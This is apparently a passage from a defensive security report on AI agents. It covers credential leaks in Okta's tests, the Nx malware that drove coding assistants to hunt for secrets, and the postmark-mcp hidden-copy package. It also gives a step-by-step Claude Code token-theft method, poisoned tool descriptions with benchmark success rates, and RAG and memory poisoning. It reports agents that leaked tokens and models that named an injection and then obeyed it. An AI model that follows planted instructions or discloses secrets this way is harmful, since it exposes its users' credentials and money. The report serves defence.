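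In other tests, models based on Claude often recognised malicious undertones, especially after repeated attempts, and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One acknowledged it had live credentials in its context and refused to write code that would expose them. This caution lasts only as long as the conversation, and whoever controls the account can restart the agent or delete its long-term memory. Other agents were erratic. One handed over the refresh token for a test Gmail account, then immediately warned that the token was no longer safe and should be replaced. Another refused even to explain how it stored a session token until the researchers told it that the method was public knowledge.

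Kirk and Daly give no success rates, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how often. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk says that tricking an agent in this way is long, slow work. That gives some protection against a thief in a hurry, but not against one who has the owner's account overnight. Okta has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should manage agents as they manage employees' accounts, but the narrower point that an agent cannot reveal a secret it has no means of reading holds regardless.

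### Malware that addresses the assistant

An impostor can be a program. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building JavaScript software. When a developer installed one, it searched the computer for credentials and for command-line coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found an assistant, it started it and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. Some assistants complied and others refused.

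The malware ran under the developer's login, so its requests reached the assistants the same way as requests typed at the keyboard. It also started the assistants with options that switch off requests for approval. These options exist for developers who want to leave an assistant working unattended, but any program running as the developer can use them too, so approval requests give no protection against an impostor with that access.

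The refusals show that a model handling a request can sometimes help even when it is wrong about who wrote it. A request to search the whole computer for wallets and keys is unusual from anyone, and refusing it barely inconveniences an honest developer. Refusal offers much less protection against routine requests, such as paying an invoice or editing a README.

### Separate permissions for separate sites

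The simplest lesson from the Hacktron test is that signing in to a minor service should not produce a token that gives access to an important one. Trent calls for companies to separate community identity from production identity, so that a forum's tokens cannot be used for ChatGPT, Codex or GitHub. People wouldn't need a different password for each site, because the identity service can check a person once and then issue each site its own token, with the audience restriction described earlier and a scope no wider than the site needs. A forum, for example, needs only a member's name and perhaps her email address.

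Narrow tokens do not help when a thief steals the user's assistant session itself, for example through a fake sign-in page. OpenAI offers some protection against this through an optional setting for ChatGPT and Codex accounts. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* describes it as providing stronger sign-in, stricter account recovery and less exposure from compromised sessions. According to codepipelines' *OpenAI Adds Advanced Account Security* (2026), an unsigned summary, the setting replaces passwords with physical security keys or passkeys (cryptographic credentials stored on a device). It also ends recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions and alerts the user to new logins.

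A passkey works only with the site it was created for, so a fake page cannot relay it the way it can relay a password and a code. But stronger sign-in would probably not have stopped Hacktron. Its researchers used what the identity service had issued after employees signed in properly. Shorter sessions might have reduced the number of accounts they could take over.

### Renewed authentication and a second device

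A service can also require fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action. When the assistant requests a payment, the payment provider refuses it until the clerk uses her passkey again. A thief who has only a copy of her session cannot do this, and persuading the model does not help him because the model has no part in the check.

How much this helps depends on how long each renewal allows payments and which payments it allows. Suppose the clerk renews her sign-in six times during a ten-hour session, and each renewal allows payments for five minutes. Payments are then possible for 30 minutes, or 5% of the session. A thief who tries at a random moment will usually fail, but one who can watch the session will wait for the clerk to renew it. The provider can prevent this by tying each proof to a single payment, with its amount and account number, so that it can't be used for any other.

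For that to work, the clerk has to know what she is approving. The provider should send the amount and recipient directly to her phone, because malware could alter what her computer displays, and an assistant following a thief's orders could misdescribe the payment. The thief must also have no control over the second device. In Okta's test, a confirmation request sent to Telegram would have gone to the attacker. A thief who registers his own authentication method, as the attacker in the Huntress campaign did, could also approve the requests himself. Adding a device should therefore require approval from an existing one.

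People also weaken these checks for convenience. In another of Okta's experiments, the user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain Keychain items, which removed the prompt for each use. That permission still applied when the attacker was directing the agent, so the agent, running on Sonnet 4.5, was able to fetch a Wi-Fi password and send it to the attacker over Telegram.

If confirming the $12,400 invoice takes the clerk ten seconds, worth about ten cents, it is worthwhile under the earlier rule for holding payments whenever the chance of an impostor exceeds about 1 in 124,000. The firm can reasonably ask her to confirm every payment of that size.

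An assistant cannot ask a clerk to confirm every mail search, because it may read dozens of messages to answer one question. A clerk who had to approve each of them would soon stop using the assistant or approve every request without reading it. Asking the user to authenticate again therefore protects payments and account changes much better than it protects confidential information, and a thief who has taken over the clerk's session can still read her mail.

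### Recognising the user by style or habit

For actions too frequent to confirm, the model might try to recognise its user. It could learn the clerk's vocabulary and usual working hours from the many requests it has read, and treat requests that don't match as suspect. This would at least be a check on who wrote a request, which no other part of the deployment provides.

However, a short request such as "Pay the paper supplier's invoice" contains almost no style to check. People also write differently on a phone or when tired, and some dictate their requests or have another program draft them. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 1% of the clerk's requests and she makes 40 a day. If the errors are independent, the check will wrongly reject at least one request on about a third of her working days (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%). Because impostors are rare, nearly all alarms would be false, as in the earlier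 base-rate calculation.

A thief can also imitate the account's owner. Her past requests may be visible in the hijacked account, and he can ask a language model to write in the same manner. A check on her habits would therefore catch careless intruders and malware with a fixed script more reliably than a thief who had prepared for it. The check also has little to find when a thief asks for what she usually asks for, as Hacktron did with its README.

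Every user would lose privacy, even those who are never attacked. The host would have to keep a profile of how each employee writes and when she works, and an employer might also use it to infer that she was ill or distracted. A distinctive style can connect her to things she has written anonymously elsewhere. If the profile leaks, she can't replace her way of writing as she would a password.

A firm could limit the harm from false alarms by using writing style only to trigger another check. When a request seemed out of character, the host would ask the clerk for her passkey, and a false alarm would delay her by ten seconds. The host already has better signals, such as a new device or an unfamiliar address, that don't require a profile of her writing. For payments, which she should confirm anyway, recognising her style adds almost nothing. Style recognition is most useful against a long run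 of unusual reading, such as a request at three in the morning to summarise every contract in the mailbox, but the amount and type of data requested would probably expose the thief first.

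## Compromised tools and connectors

A tool may not do what the clerk intended, even if she wrote the request herself. The program that runs may not match the description the model reads. An attacker who controls a tool can tamper with it in three ways.

- **Extra action:** the program does something its description does not mention, such as copying a message to the attacker.
- **False result:** the program returns untrue information, such as confirmation of a payment it never made.
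- **Poisoned description:** the text describing the tool contains instructions meant for the model.

The shopping example from Siu and colleagues combines the first two. Redirecting the order is an extra action, and the normal confirmation is a false result. The confirmation delays discovery because nobody has a reason to complain until the parcel fails to arrive.

Of these attacks, only a poisoned description has to influence the model to work. A well-trained model can defeat that attack by ignoring the instructions in the description, but no training affects what a program does once the model has called it. A false result can also mislead the model later in the task, such as when a wrong exchange rate makes it overpay, but the attack in the shopping example succeeds without any further mistake by the model.

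### postmark-mcp, September 2025

Postmark, a service companies use to send email from their software, offers an MCP server for agents and publishes the server's code on GitHub. In September 2025 an outsider copied this code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company was not involved with the package and had not previously published its MCP server on npm.

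Koi, a security company, found one added line in version 1.0.16. For each email an agent sent, the attack worked as follows.

1. The model called the email tool with the recipient, subject and text that the user wanted.
2. The program added a blind copy (BCC), which goes to a further address that the other recipients cannot see. The package's author controlled this address.
3. Postmark's service delivered the email to the intended recipient and the copy to the author.
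4. The tool reported that it had sent the email.

The tool's report of success was true but incomplete, so the attacker only had to add an action. The model could read the tool's description, its own request and that report, none of which revealed the extra recipient. A programming agent with access to the installed files might have found the added line of code if asked to inspect the package, but an ordinary request to send an email gave it no reason to look. Koi advised users to check their email logs, where they could find the copies.

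The *postmark-mcp* package appears to have turned malicious within days of its first upload. The Hacker News (2025) dates that upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. Two entries in ReversingLabs' record of the package support this, since they appear to put versions 1.0.9 and 1.0.18 only about two days apart. Koi suggests that the package's author spent much longer earning users' trust. It describes 15 harmless versions and 1,500 downloads "every single week", and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. But The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total, so the package could have had 1,500 in one week, but not every week for months.

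Koi also estimated that the tool was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, that each belonged to a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi, which sells software for detecting such packages, acknowledges that these are guesses. Some downloads were of harmless versions, and others may have come from automated systems. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim.

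The author deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from users' computers. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared.

Some packages do harm before an agent calls any tool. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for Postgres, a database program. The package's code ran during installation and sent out information, including the computer's name.

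### Rewritten connector settings in Claude Code

An attacker can change the address where an agent looks for a connector without tampering with the genuine connector. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the security company did this to Claude Code, a programming agent. One file held the connectors' addresses, their OAuth tokens and a record of the folders the user trusted, and any program running under the user's login could edit it.

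1. The user installs a malicious npm package, and its installation script runs automatically.
2. The script marks folders where developers often keep their projects as trusted, so Claude Code will not ask for approval when the user opens a project there.
3. The user opens a project that contains the attacker's hook, a command that Claude Code runs when a session starts. The hook replaces a connector's address with that of a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The demonstration used Atlassian's connector, which gives access to a company's task lists and documents.
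4. Claude Code connects through the proxy, which captures the token and forwards the traffic to Atlassian. The connector continues to work normally.
5. The hook runs again at every start. If the user corrects the address, the hook changes it back. If she replaces the token, the proxy captures the new one.

Audience restriction does not prevent this theft, because the thief can use the token at the service that issued it. Checking where requests come from may not help either. Mitiga's researchers got Claude to use a captured token for them, and they show an Atlassian log entry with an Anthropic address, which they say a company using Claude Code would normally expect. Someone who controlled the proxy could presumably also alter tool results and descriptions, although Mitiga demonstrated only token theft.

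Mitiga reported the finding to Anthropic on 10 April 2026. Mitiga says Anthropic replied two days later that the report was out of scope because the user had to give initial consent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* compares this reply with Anthropic's response to TrustFall, an earlier finding by the security company Adversa, when Anthropic also argued that the user had already consented to what might follow.

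The best argument for Anthropic's position is that the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. Such code could also copy files, steal browser sessions or replace Claude Code with an altered version. If every consequence of malware counted as a flaw in the program it altered, almost every program would count as flawed. Mitiga itself calls the decision "defensible on those terms".

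Mitiga objects that the hook keeps this attack going, whereas typical malicious packages take what they can during installation and then stop. This overstates the difference, since other malware can also arrange to start again. But when the user replaces the stolen token, which is the usual response to a theft, the attacker gets the new one too. The appeal to consent is also weak, because the user agreed to install a package but never agreed to send her Atlassian token to a stranger, and the script marked the folders as trusted without asking her.

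Anthropic can reasonably decline to call this a vulnerability in Claude Code and still make the attack harder. For example, Claude Code could ask for approval whenever a connector's address changes and store its record of approvals where ordinary programs cannot edit it. In *Claude Code MCP Attack Enables Persistent Token Theft*, Underhill (2026) recommends that firms keep a list of approved addresses and monitor the settings file for changes. He also suggests storing tokens in an encrypted keychain, but that would not protect a token once Claude Code sent it through the attacker's proxy.

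### The mcp-remote flaw and claims of exploitation

Some agent hosts use a program called mcp-remote to connect to remote MCP servers. A vulnerability in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, let a malicious server run operating-system commands on the computer connecting to it. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, includes a vulnerable copy of mcp-remote to demonstrate the attack. The attack targets the connecting program, so it does not depend on the model making a mistake.

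A working demonstration does not show that criminals have used a flaw. *AI Agent Security Breach via MCP Protocol Exploited in CVE-2025-6514*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, claims that attackers exploited the flaw in an incident that affected over 500,000 developers. The entry is labelled "AI generated", gets the full name of MCP wrong, and names no victim or specific attack. The articles it lists include notices for a security workshop and a tutorial on using Claude for technical support. The 500,000 may be an estimate of how many people the flaw exposed, but the entry provides no evidence that anyone attacked them. A firm with a vulnerable copy of the software should still replace it, because attacks can go unreported.

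### Instructions in a tool's description

The security company Invariant Labs disclosed the poisoned-description attack in April 2025, according to *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026). The company showed that hidden instructions could make Claude Desktop and Cursor, a programming application, leak data.

The attack works because the host gives the model the descriptions of all available tools before the model chooses one. Suppose the clerk adds a currency-conversion server to the accounts-payable assistant, and the server's description includes a false compliance rule about which account should receive payments. When she asks the assistant to pay the paper supplier, the model reads that rule alongside the payment tool's description. If it follows the rule, it sends the money to the wrong account. The payments connector works correctly. The currency server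 needs no payment credential, and the model may never call it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *MCPTox* that an effective poisoned tool description specifies when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. When they put attacks written for tool results into descriptions, almost none succeeded, which they attribute to the attacks lacking a condition for when to act. An instruction in a tool result is the latest thing the model has read, while one in a description must remain relevant until the user makes a suitable request.

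A careful model could recognize that a currency tool should not set rules for payments. But a model that ignored every instruction in tool descriptions would use its tools badly, because legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as to use another tool for a certain kind of file.

### How often poisoned descriptions succeed

MCPTox is the best-known benchmark for this attack. Wang and colleagues used tools from real MCP servers and added one poisoned tool in each test. Shaikh and Montaruli ran a newer study in July 2026 with a small test server and a malicious one. They also varied the framework, the software that links the model to its tools.

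| | Wang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tools | 353 tools from 45 real servers | 5 tools on one test server |
| Attacks | 1,348 test cases | 45 scenarios |
| Models | 20 model settings | 18 models, in up to 12 frameworks each |
| What counts as success | The model requests a harmful call to a legitimate tool | The agent sends a harmful call, or the researchers' server receives a request |
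| Overall success rate | 36.5% | 22.9% |
| Lowest rate | 5.1%, Qwen3-14b without reasoning | 0.4%, Claude Fable 5 |
| Highest rate | 72.8%, o1-mini | 49.7%, Amazon Nova Pro |

The studies used different attacks, models and definitions of success, so the fall from 36.5% to 22.9% does not measure how much models improved. Wang and colleagues' count of 1,348 cases is also uncertain, because the three attack types they list add up to 1,497.

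In MCPTox, the most effective attacks changed an input to a tool call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. Attacks meant to make the model call an unrelated tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's function and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. A changed input is probably harder to notice than an unrelated call, because the action still looks like what the user requested. For example, an attack could change the account number in a payment that a clerk requested.

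The models tested in MCPTox rarely recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction without refusing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but their evidence is mixed. Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for all four sizes of Qwen3. But the 14-billion-parameter version was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, with or without reasoning. Shaikh and Montaruli found that attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, compared with 14.5% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Mistral's larger and newer models, however, were more vulnerable than its smaller or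 older ones. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter more than the model's general ability.

In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model described the instruction as a prompt injection and then followed it anyway. A host that relied on the model's written warnings would not have stopped these attacks, because it would have received the warning too late or ignored it and let the call go through.

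To check whether attacks had worked, Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in a file and ran a server to receive stolen data. The secret reached that server in 12.1% of the successful attacks, and in another 23.0%, the server received a request that did not contain the secret. Most of the other successful attacks could not have sent that server a request. In 1,067 cases, the model called a tool on the malicious server that only recorded the call and returned a placeholder answer. A real attacker would have received whatever data was in those calls.

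All 45 scenarios drew on published techniques, so some models may have encountered similar attacks in training. New attacks may succeed more often. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a success rate of 84.2% for MCP-ITP, a program that generates poisoned descriptions automatically. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes other successors to MCPTox, including ShareLock, which divides an attack among several descriptions. The paper also warns that an evaluation can mislead if its definition of success depends partly on which cases the researchers labelled as attacks.

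### What the surrounding software contributes

None of the 12 configurations that Shaikh and Montaruli tested checked descriptions for hidden instructions. Nine had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, which the paper presents as evidence that resistance comes from the model. The framework still made a difference for individual models, with the median model's success rate varying by 10.2 percentage points across these nine configurations.

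The other three had unusual rates because of how they were built. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked malicious tools that copied a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call the attacker wanted. The rate was 34.4% in smolagents, where the model writes code to use its tools. The developers of Pydantic AI and AG2 did not design these features to stop poisoned descriptions, but others could adopt them for that purpose.

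Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. Maintainers of the MCP software kit said the host should review tool calls. LangChain, the most downloaded of the frameworks tested, replied that its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft said that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes such servers as trusted.

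Microsoft's argument is sound for extra actions and false results, since a user who relies on a server to send her mail has to trust it with that mail. It is less convincing for poisoned descriptions, because a server's description can affect tasks the user never trusted that server with. The clerk trusts the currency server to supply exchange rates, but its description can affect a payment made through another company's server.

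Surveys of public servers don't show how common this danger is. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a study of 7,973 remote MCP servers, 40.55% of which had no authentication, as a sign that their scenario is realistic. But authentication identifies the client to the server. It doesn't show whether the server is honest, since a malicious server can require everyone to sign in and a harmless one, such as a public weather service, may not need to know who is asking.

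### Changes after the user has approved a tool

A server can provide a harmless tool description when a user approves it and replace it with a poisoned one later, which security researchers call a rug pull. In every configuration that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, the client fetched the list of tools at most once per session and never compared it with the previous list. A new description could therefore enter the model's input at the next session without anyone approving it.

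The program can also change while the description stays the same, as happened with postmark-mcp. The program on a local server changes when the user installs an update. The operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time, and the firm has no copy to inspect.

### Which countermeasures stop which tampering

The firm can limit these changes, or the damage they do, in five ways. Each works only under certain conditions.

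| Countermeasure | Extra action | False result | Poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version of a local server | Stops it if it arrives in a later update | Stops it if it arrives in a later update | Stops it if it arrives in a later update |
| Signature | Stops changes made without the publisher's key | Stops changes made without the publisher's key | The same, if the signature covers the description |
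| Renewed review of changed definitions | No | No | Can stop one added after approval |
| Isolation | Stops one that needs access outside the sandbox | No | Stops one that the model handling the task never reads |
| Restricted outgoing traffic | Stops data going to a forbidden address | No | Stops an instructed transfer to a forbidden address |

**Pinned versions.** A firm pins a version when it installs one exact release and turns off automatic updates. It can also record a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would not have received the added line. Pinning would not have helped someone who first installed the package two days later and pinned the malicious version. It also cannot keep a remote server's program at one version, because that program runs on someone else's computer.

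Pinning delays security fixes too. A firm that pinned a vulnerable version of mcp-remote would keep the flaw until it changed the pin. As a middle course, a firm could wait two weeks before installing ordinary updates but install security fixes sooner. A two-week wait would have avoided postmark-mcp's malicious version, which OSV listed after nine days. But waiting helps only if someone else discovers the problem in that time, and an attacker may describe a malicious update as an urgent security fix.

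**Signatures.** A publisher can sign a release with a secret key so that the firm can check that nobody without the key has altered it. *AEGIS* (2026) cites two proposals, ETDI and a Secure Tool Manifest, that aim to protect tool definitions in a similar way. A tool description with a valid signature can still be poisoned, because the publisher may have written it that way.

Whether a signature check would have blocked postmark-mcp depends on whose signature the firm required. A check for Postmark's signature would have blocked every version, because Postmark did not publish the package. Version 1.0.16 would have passed a check that required only that the same person sign each update, because the package's author released the malicious change himself.

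A valid signature does not protect against an attacker who has compromised the publisher. Suppose a payment provider distributes a connector that firms run on their own computers, and an attacker takes over the provider's release system. The attacker publishes an update that replaces the account number in every payment, and the system signs it as usual. The firms' computers verify the signature and install the update. The signature shows that the update came from the provider's release system, but not who controlled that system.

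The provider can reduce this risk by requiring two employees to approve each release with keys on separate devices. Outside developers can also rebuild the program from its public source code and compare it with the signed copy. This reveals tampering if the attacker changed only the finished program. If the attacker also changed the source code, the copies will match, and someone has to notice the change in the code.

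**Renewed review.** To detect a rug pull, the host can store a hash of each tool's name, description and expected inputs when someone approves it. If any of these changes, the host withholds the tool until someone approves the new definition. This can stop a poisoned description added later, if the reviewer recognises it. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose author could add the hidden email recipient without changing the tool's definition.

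The clerk is probably the wrong reviewer, because she can't judge technical text and wants to get on with her payments. An automatic scanner can help but misses many attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli built one that checked for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine contained legitimate instructions for the model to use another tool. A scanner that reads each description separately may also miss an attack split across several descriptions, as in ShareLock.

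*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes another approach, TRUSTDESC, which replaces the publisher's description of a tool with one generated from the tool's code. The new description leaves out instructions that don't correspond to anything the program does, and it might also reveal an extra action. TRUSTDESC requires access to the code, so a firm could not use it on a remote server whose operator keeps the code private.

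**Isolation.** If the firm installs a package in a sandbox without access to Claude Code's settings, the package's installation script cannot rewrite them. A sandbox could also limit what a malicious server can do through the mcp-remote flaw. But Siu and colleagues point out that sandboxing does not prevent misuse of permitted functions. A sandbox that lets an email tool send email may also let it add a hidden recipient.

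To guard against poisoned descriptions, the firm should separate model sessions as well as programs. It could use one session for currency questions and another for payments, each with only the tools it needs. The payment session would then never receive the currency server's description. The firm would still have to control what passes between the sessions. The currency session can send an exchange rate as a number, but if it can also send free text, it may pass on the poisoned instruction.

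The firm can restrict outgoing traffic by allowing each local server to contact only the addresses it needs. If this restriction had applied during installation, it would have blocked the data that the false Postgres package sent out. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the program sent hidden copies of emails through Postmark, the one service it had to contact. To block those copies, the firm would have needed a rule about email recipients, enforced outside the compromised tool. A remote server is harder to restrict, because the firm can decide what to send it but not where its operator sends the data next.

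None of these measures detects a false result from a tool that was malicious when the firm first installed it. If the payments connector diverts $12,400 but reports that the correct payment was made, the assistant receives no sign of the theft. The firm could discover it by downloading its bank statement through a separate connection and comparing the recipient's account number with the one in the assistant's request. A daily comparison would usually reveal the theft within a day of the payment appearing on the statement, though perhaps too late to recover the money.

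## False data from compromised sources

A firm can detect a payments connector that diverts money by comparing its bank statement with the assistant's payment requests. This check misses the theft if a thief has changed a supplier's account number in the firm's ledger. The assistant then requests a payment to the thief's account, the payment service makes it, and the bank statement matches the request. Every connector has worked correctly, and the model has read a false account number but no instructions from the thief.

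*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this kind of attack judgment manipulation. An agent has to read data to make decisions, so an attacker who controls the data can influence those decisions even if the agent never mistakes it for a command.

### One changed record

The earlier theft of the machinery supplier's $40,000 was an attack of this kind. Suppose the thief used an administrator's stolen password to change the supplier's account number in the ledger. The supplier invoices the firm for $40,000 every week and leaves out its bank details because the firm has them on file. Each time, the assistant pays the thief and correctly tells the clerk that it has paid the account on file.

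The model cannot detect the fraud because its inputs are the same as they would be for a legitimate payment. If the supplier first complains 30 days after the first missing payment, the thief will already have received five payments, totaling $200,000, from one edit. An attacker who instead hid instructions in invoices would probably have to overcome the model's resistance to them each time.

### Why filters for instructions miss it

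Many defences against prompt injection search incoming text for instructions. Siu and colleagues point out that these filters detect patterns and do not determine which input caused an action. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* why one such defence, DataSentinel, cannot detect a false claim. DataSentinel gives a model its own instruction along with the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the text diverts the model from that instruction. A false account number does not divert the model, so DataSentinel raises no alarm.

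Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text as data, doesn't help either. The model already treats the account number as data, which is why it uses the number.

False claims do not always mislead a model. Breitinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which planted code comments, claiming that the code had passed an audit, did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, possibly because the models could examine the code itself, which was better evidence than the comments. The assistant has no comparable way to examine a bank account.

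### The same fraud against people

Human clerks also pay thieves because of false information. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated business mailbox to obtain a payment, often by announcing new bank details. The FBI puts reported losses at $3 billion in 2025, the second-largest total of any category. According to CyberScoop, most of the money moved by wire transfer. These losses include cases where staff missed obvious warnings, so they don't show how often a careful clerk would be deceived.

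In the first half of 2025, Microsoft observed a series of payroll thefts that resemble the ledger example more closely. The attackers used fake sign-in pages to take over university employees' accounts, then changed the employees' bank details in Workday, a service for managing staff and pay, so that future salaries would go to the attackers. Microsoft found no flaw in Workday, and the attack required no mistake by anyone in the payroll office. Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes similar thefts from employees in Canada.

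A clerk may know something an assistant does not, for example that the supplier has used the same bank for twenty years. The firm can give the assistant some of this knowledge by letting it read past payments. But a clerk who pays hundreds of invoices a week will rarely remember account numbers, and she relies on the ledger too.

### Authenticity, integrity and truth

Data is authentic if it comes from the source it names. It has integrity if nobody has altered it without permission since that source provided it. It is true if it matches the facts. For example, a supplier's record is true if the account it lists is the one where the supplier wants to be paid. The table applies these tests to three illustrative cases.

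| Case | Authentic? | Intact? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief edits the record through a stolen administrator account | The account is genuine, but the administrator did not make the edit | Yes, since the thief entered it | No |
| A thief changes the number directly in the database, without signing in to the ledger | The record names the administrator, but she entered a different number | No | No |
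| The supplier's bookkeeper sends the number of an account that the supplier has closed | Yes | Yes | No |

If the ledger digitally signed each record when an administrator saved it, the direct change to the database would be detectable because the signature would no longer match the number. The edit through the stolen account would still go undetected, because the ledger would sign the thief's entry like any other. The bookkeeper's mistake would also pass every signature and sign-in check, so finding it requires comparing the number with another source.

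True data can also mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added documents to a search collection that were entirely factual but answered a slightly different question from the user's. Across 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by up to 17.3. The assistant could make the same mistake by using a genuine account number that belongs to another branch of the supplier's company.

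### Biba's rule and its cost

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Kenneth Biba proposed a rule to stop less trusted data from determining more trusted actions. The rule ranks programs and data by how much the system trusts them. A program may not read data ranked below it or write to data ranked above it. In a variant, a program may read anything, but its rank falls to that of the least trusted data it has read.

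Suppose that the accounts-payable assistant works under a system where mail from outsiders has a low rank and payments require a high one. Under the strict rule, the assistant could not read an invoice. Under the variant, as under the privilege rule that David C mentions, it could read the invoice but could not make payments afterwards. The assistant could not do its job under either version.

FIDES, a security design for agents, allows an important action only if every input to it has high integrity. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) imitated this kind of check, along with the related one in CaMeL, and tested the imitation on 80 payment tasks with each of five models. It made no payments, fraudulent or legitimate. The imitation reproduced only the basic logic of these systems, and it refused to act on facts that came only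 from untrusted documents. The result therefore shows that applying the rule strictly can block legitimate payments, but it is not a fair measure of FIDES or CaMeL.

A firm can reduce this drawback by letting a check raise the rank of a particular piece of data. For example, a program could accept the amount on an invoice if it was no higher than the amount on the firm's order plus a small tolerance. The assistant could then learn from the stranger's email that a bill was due, use the order to limit the amount, and get the account from the ledger.

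This arrangement would stop a false account number in an email, but not one in the ledger. The firm has given the ledger a high rank, so Biba's rule permits a payment based on it. The rank reflects how much the firm trusts a source, and it stays the same after a thief takes that source over, until someone notices.

### Experiments with planted documents

Many agents search a collection of documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program selects the few documents that best match the question, and the model bases its answer on them. Knowledge poisoning means planting false or malicious material in such a collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the planted material can affect answers to many later questions, across many sessions.

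An early attack, PoisonedRAG, used five planted texts for each question and succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to *TRIS* (2026). *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only one text per question. Its texts contained no instructions. Each one stated the accepted answer, described invented events that had overturned it, and attributed the new answer to several authorities. A forged notice of a new bank account could take much the same form.

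Lu and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three collections on four small models. The attacks succeeded 86–91% of the time on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO. PoisonedRAG succeeded 22–46% of the time when limited to one text per question.

The highest success rates come from an unusually easy setting for the attacker. The Natural Questions collection held at most 127 genuine passages alongside the 100 planted ones, so nearly half of it was false. Success was lowest on MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages, although its questions also differed. In a separate test on HotpotQA with up to 100,000 genuine documents, the attack's success varied less with collection size than an older attack's did. Lu and colleagues did not test larger models, so the results may not apply to them.

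Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested larger models in an invented web of 15,476 articles, where agents could run unlimited searches. They asked 587 questions, ten times each, under two conditions. The search results were normal in the first condition, while in the second a single false article appeared at the top of the results for the first search.

| | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
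|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (small sample) | 98% | 93% |

The agents hardly searched more when a source was false. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls, compared with 6.45 under normal conditions, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. These were failures by the models, because several truthful articles contradicted the false one and a careful agent could have noticed the conflict. The assistant that paid from the altered ledger had no such sign that its data was false. All the models date from 2025 or earlier and received only a basic prompt, so newer agents told to compare sources may do better.

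Filters can remove some planted texts. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) looked for properties that distinguish PoisonedRAG's texts from genuine ones, and report in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that filtering by these properties brought performance close to that of an unattacked system. But PoisonedRAG's texts have a recognisable structure. In the simplest version, each begins with a copy of the question so that the search program will select it. A text that reads like an ordinary news item may be harder to filter, and Lu and colleagues did not test their attack against any defence.

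### Experiments with agent memory

Some agents keep notes from one session to the next. An attacker could try to plant a false note that the clerk had already confirmed the machinery supplier's new account by telephone. According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), such an attack works only if the agent stores the false information, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

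AgentPoison, an early attack of this kind, showed that attackers could take control of an agent's actions by planting a memory, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). A later attack, MINJA, planted memories using only ordinary queries to the agent. Its developers claimed that they stored the false memory over 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour over 70% of the time on most datasets. But according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), they tested it largely under idealised conditions.

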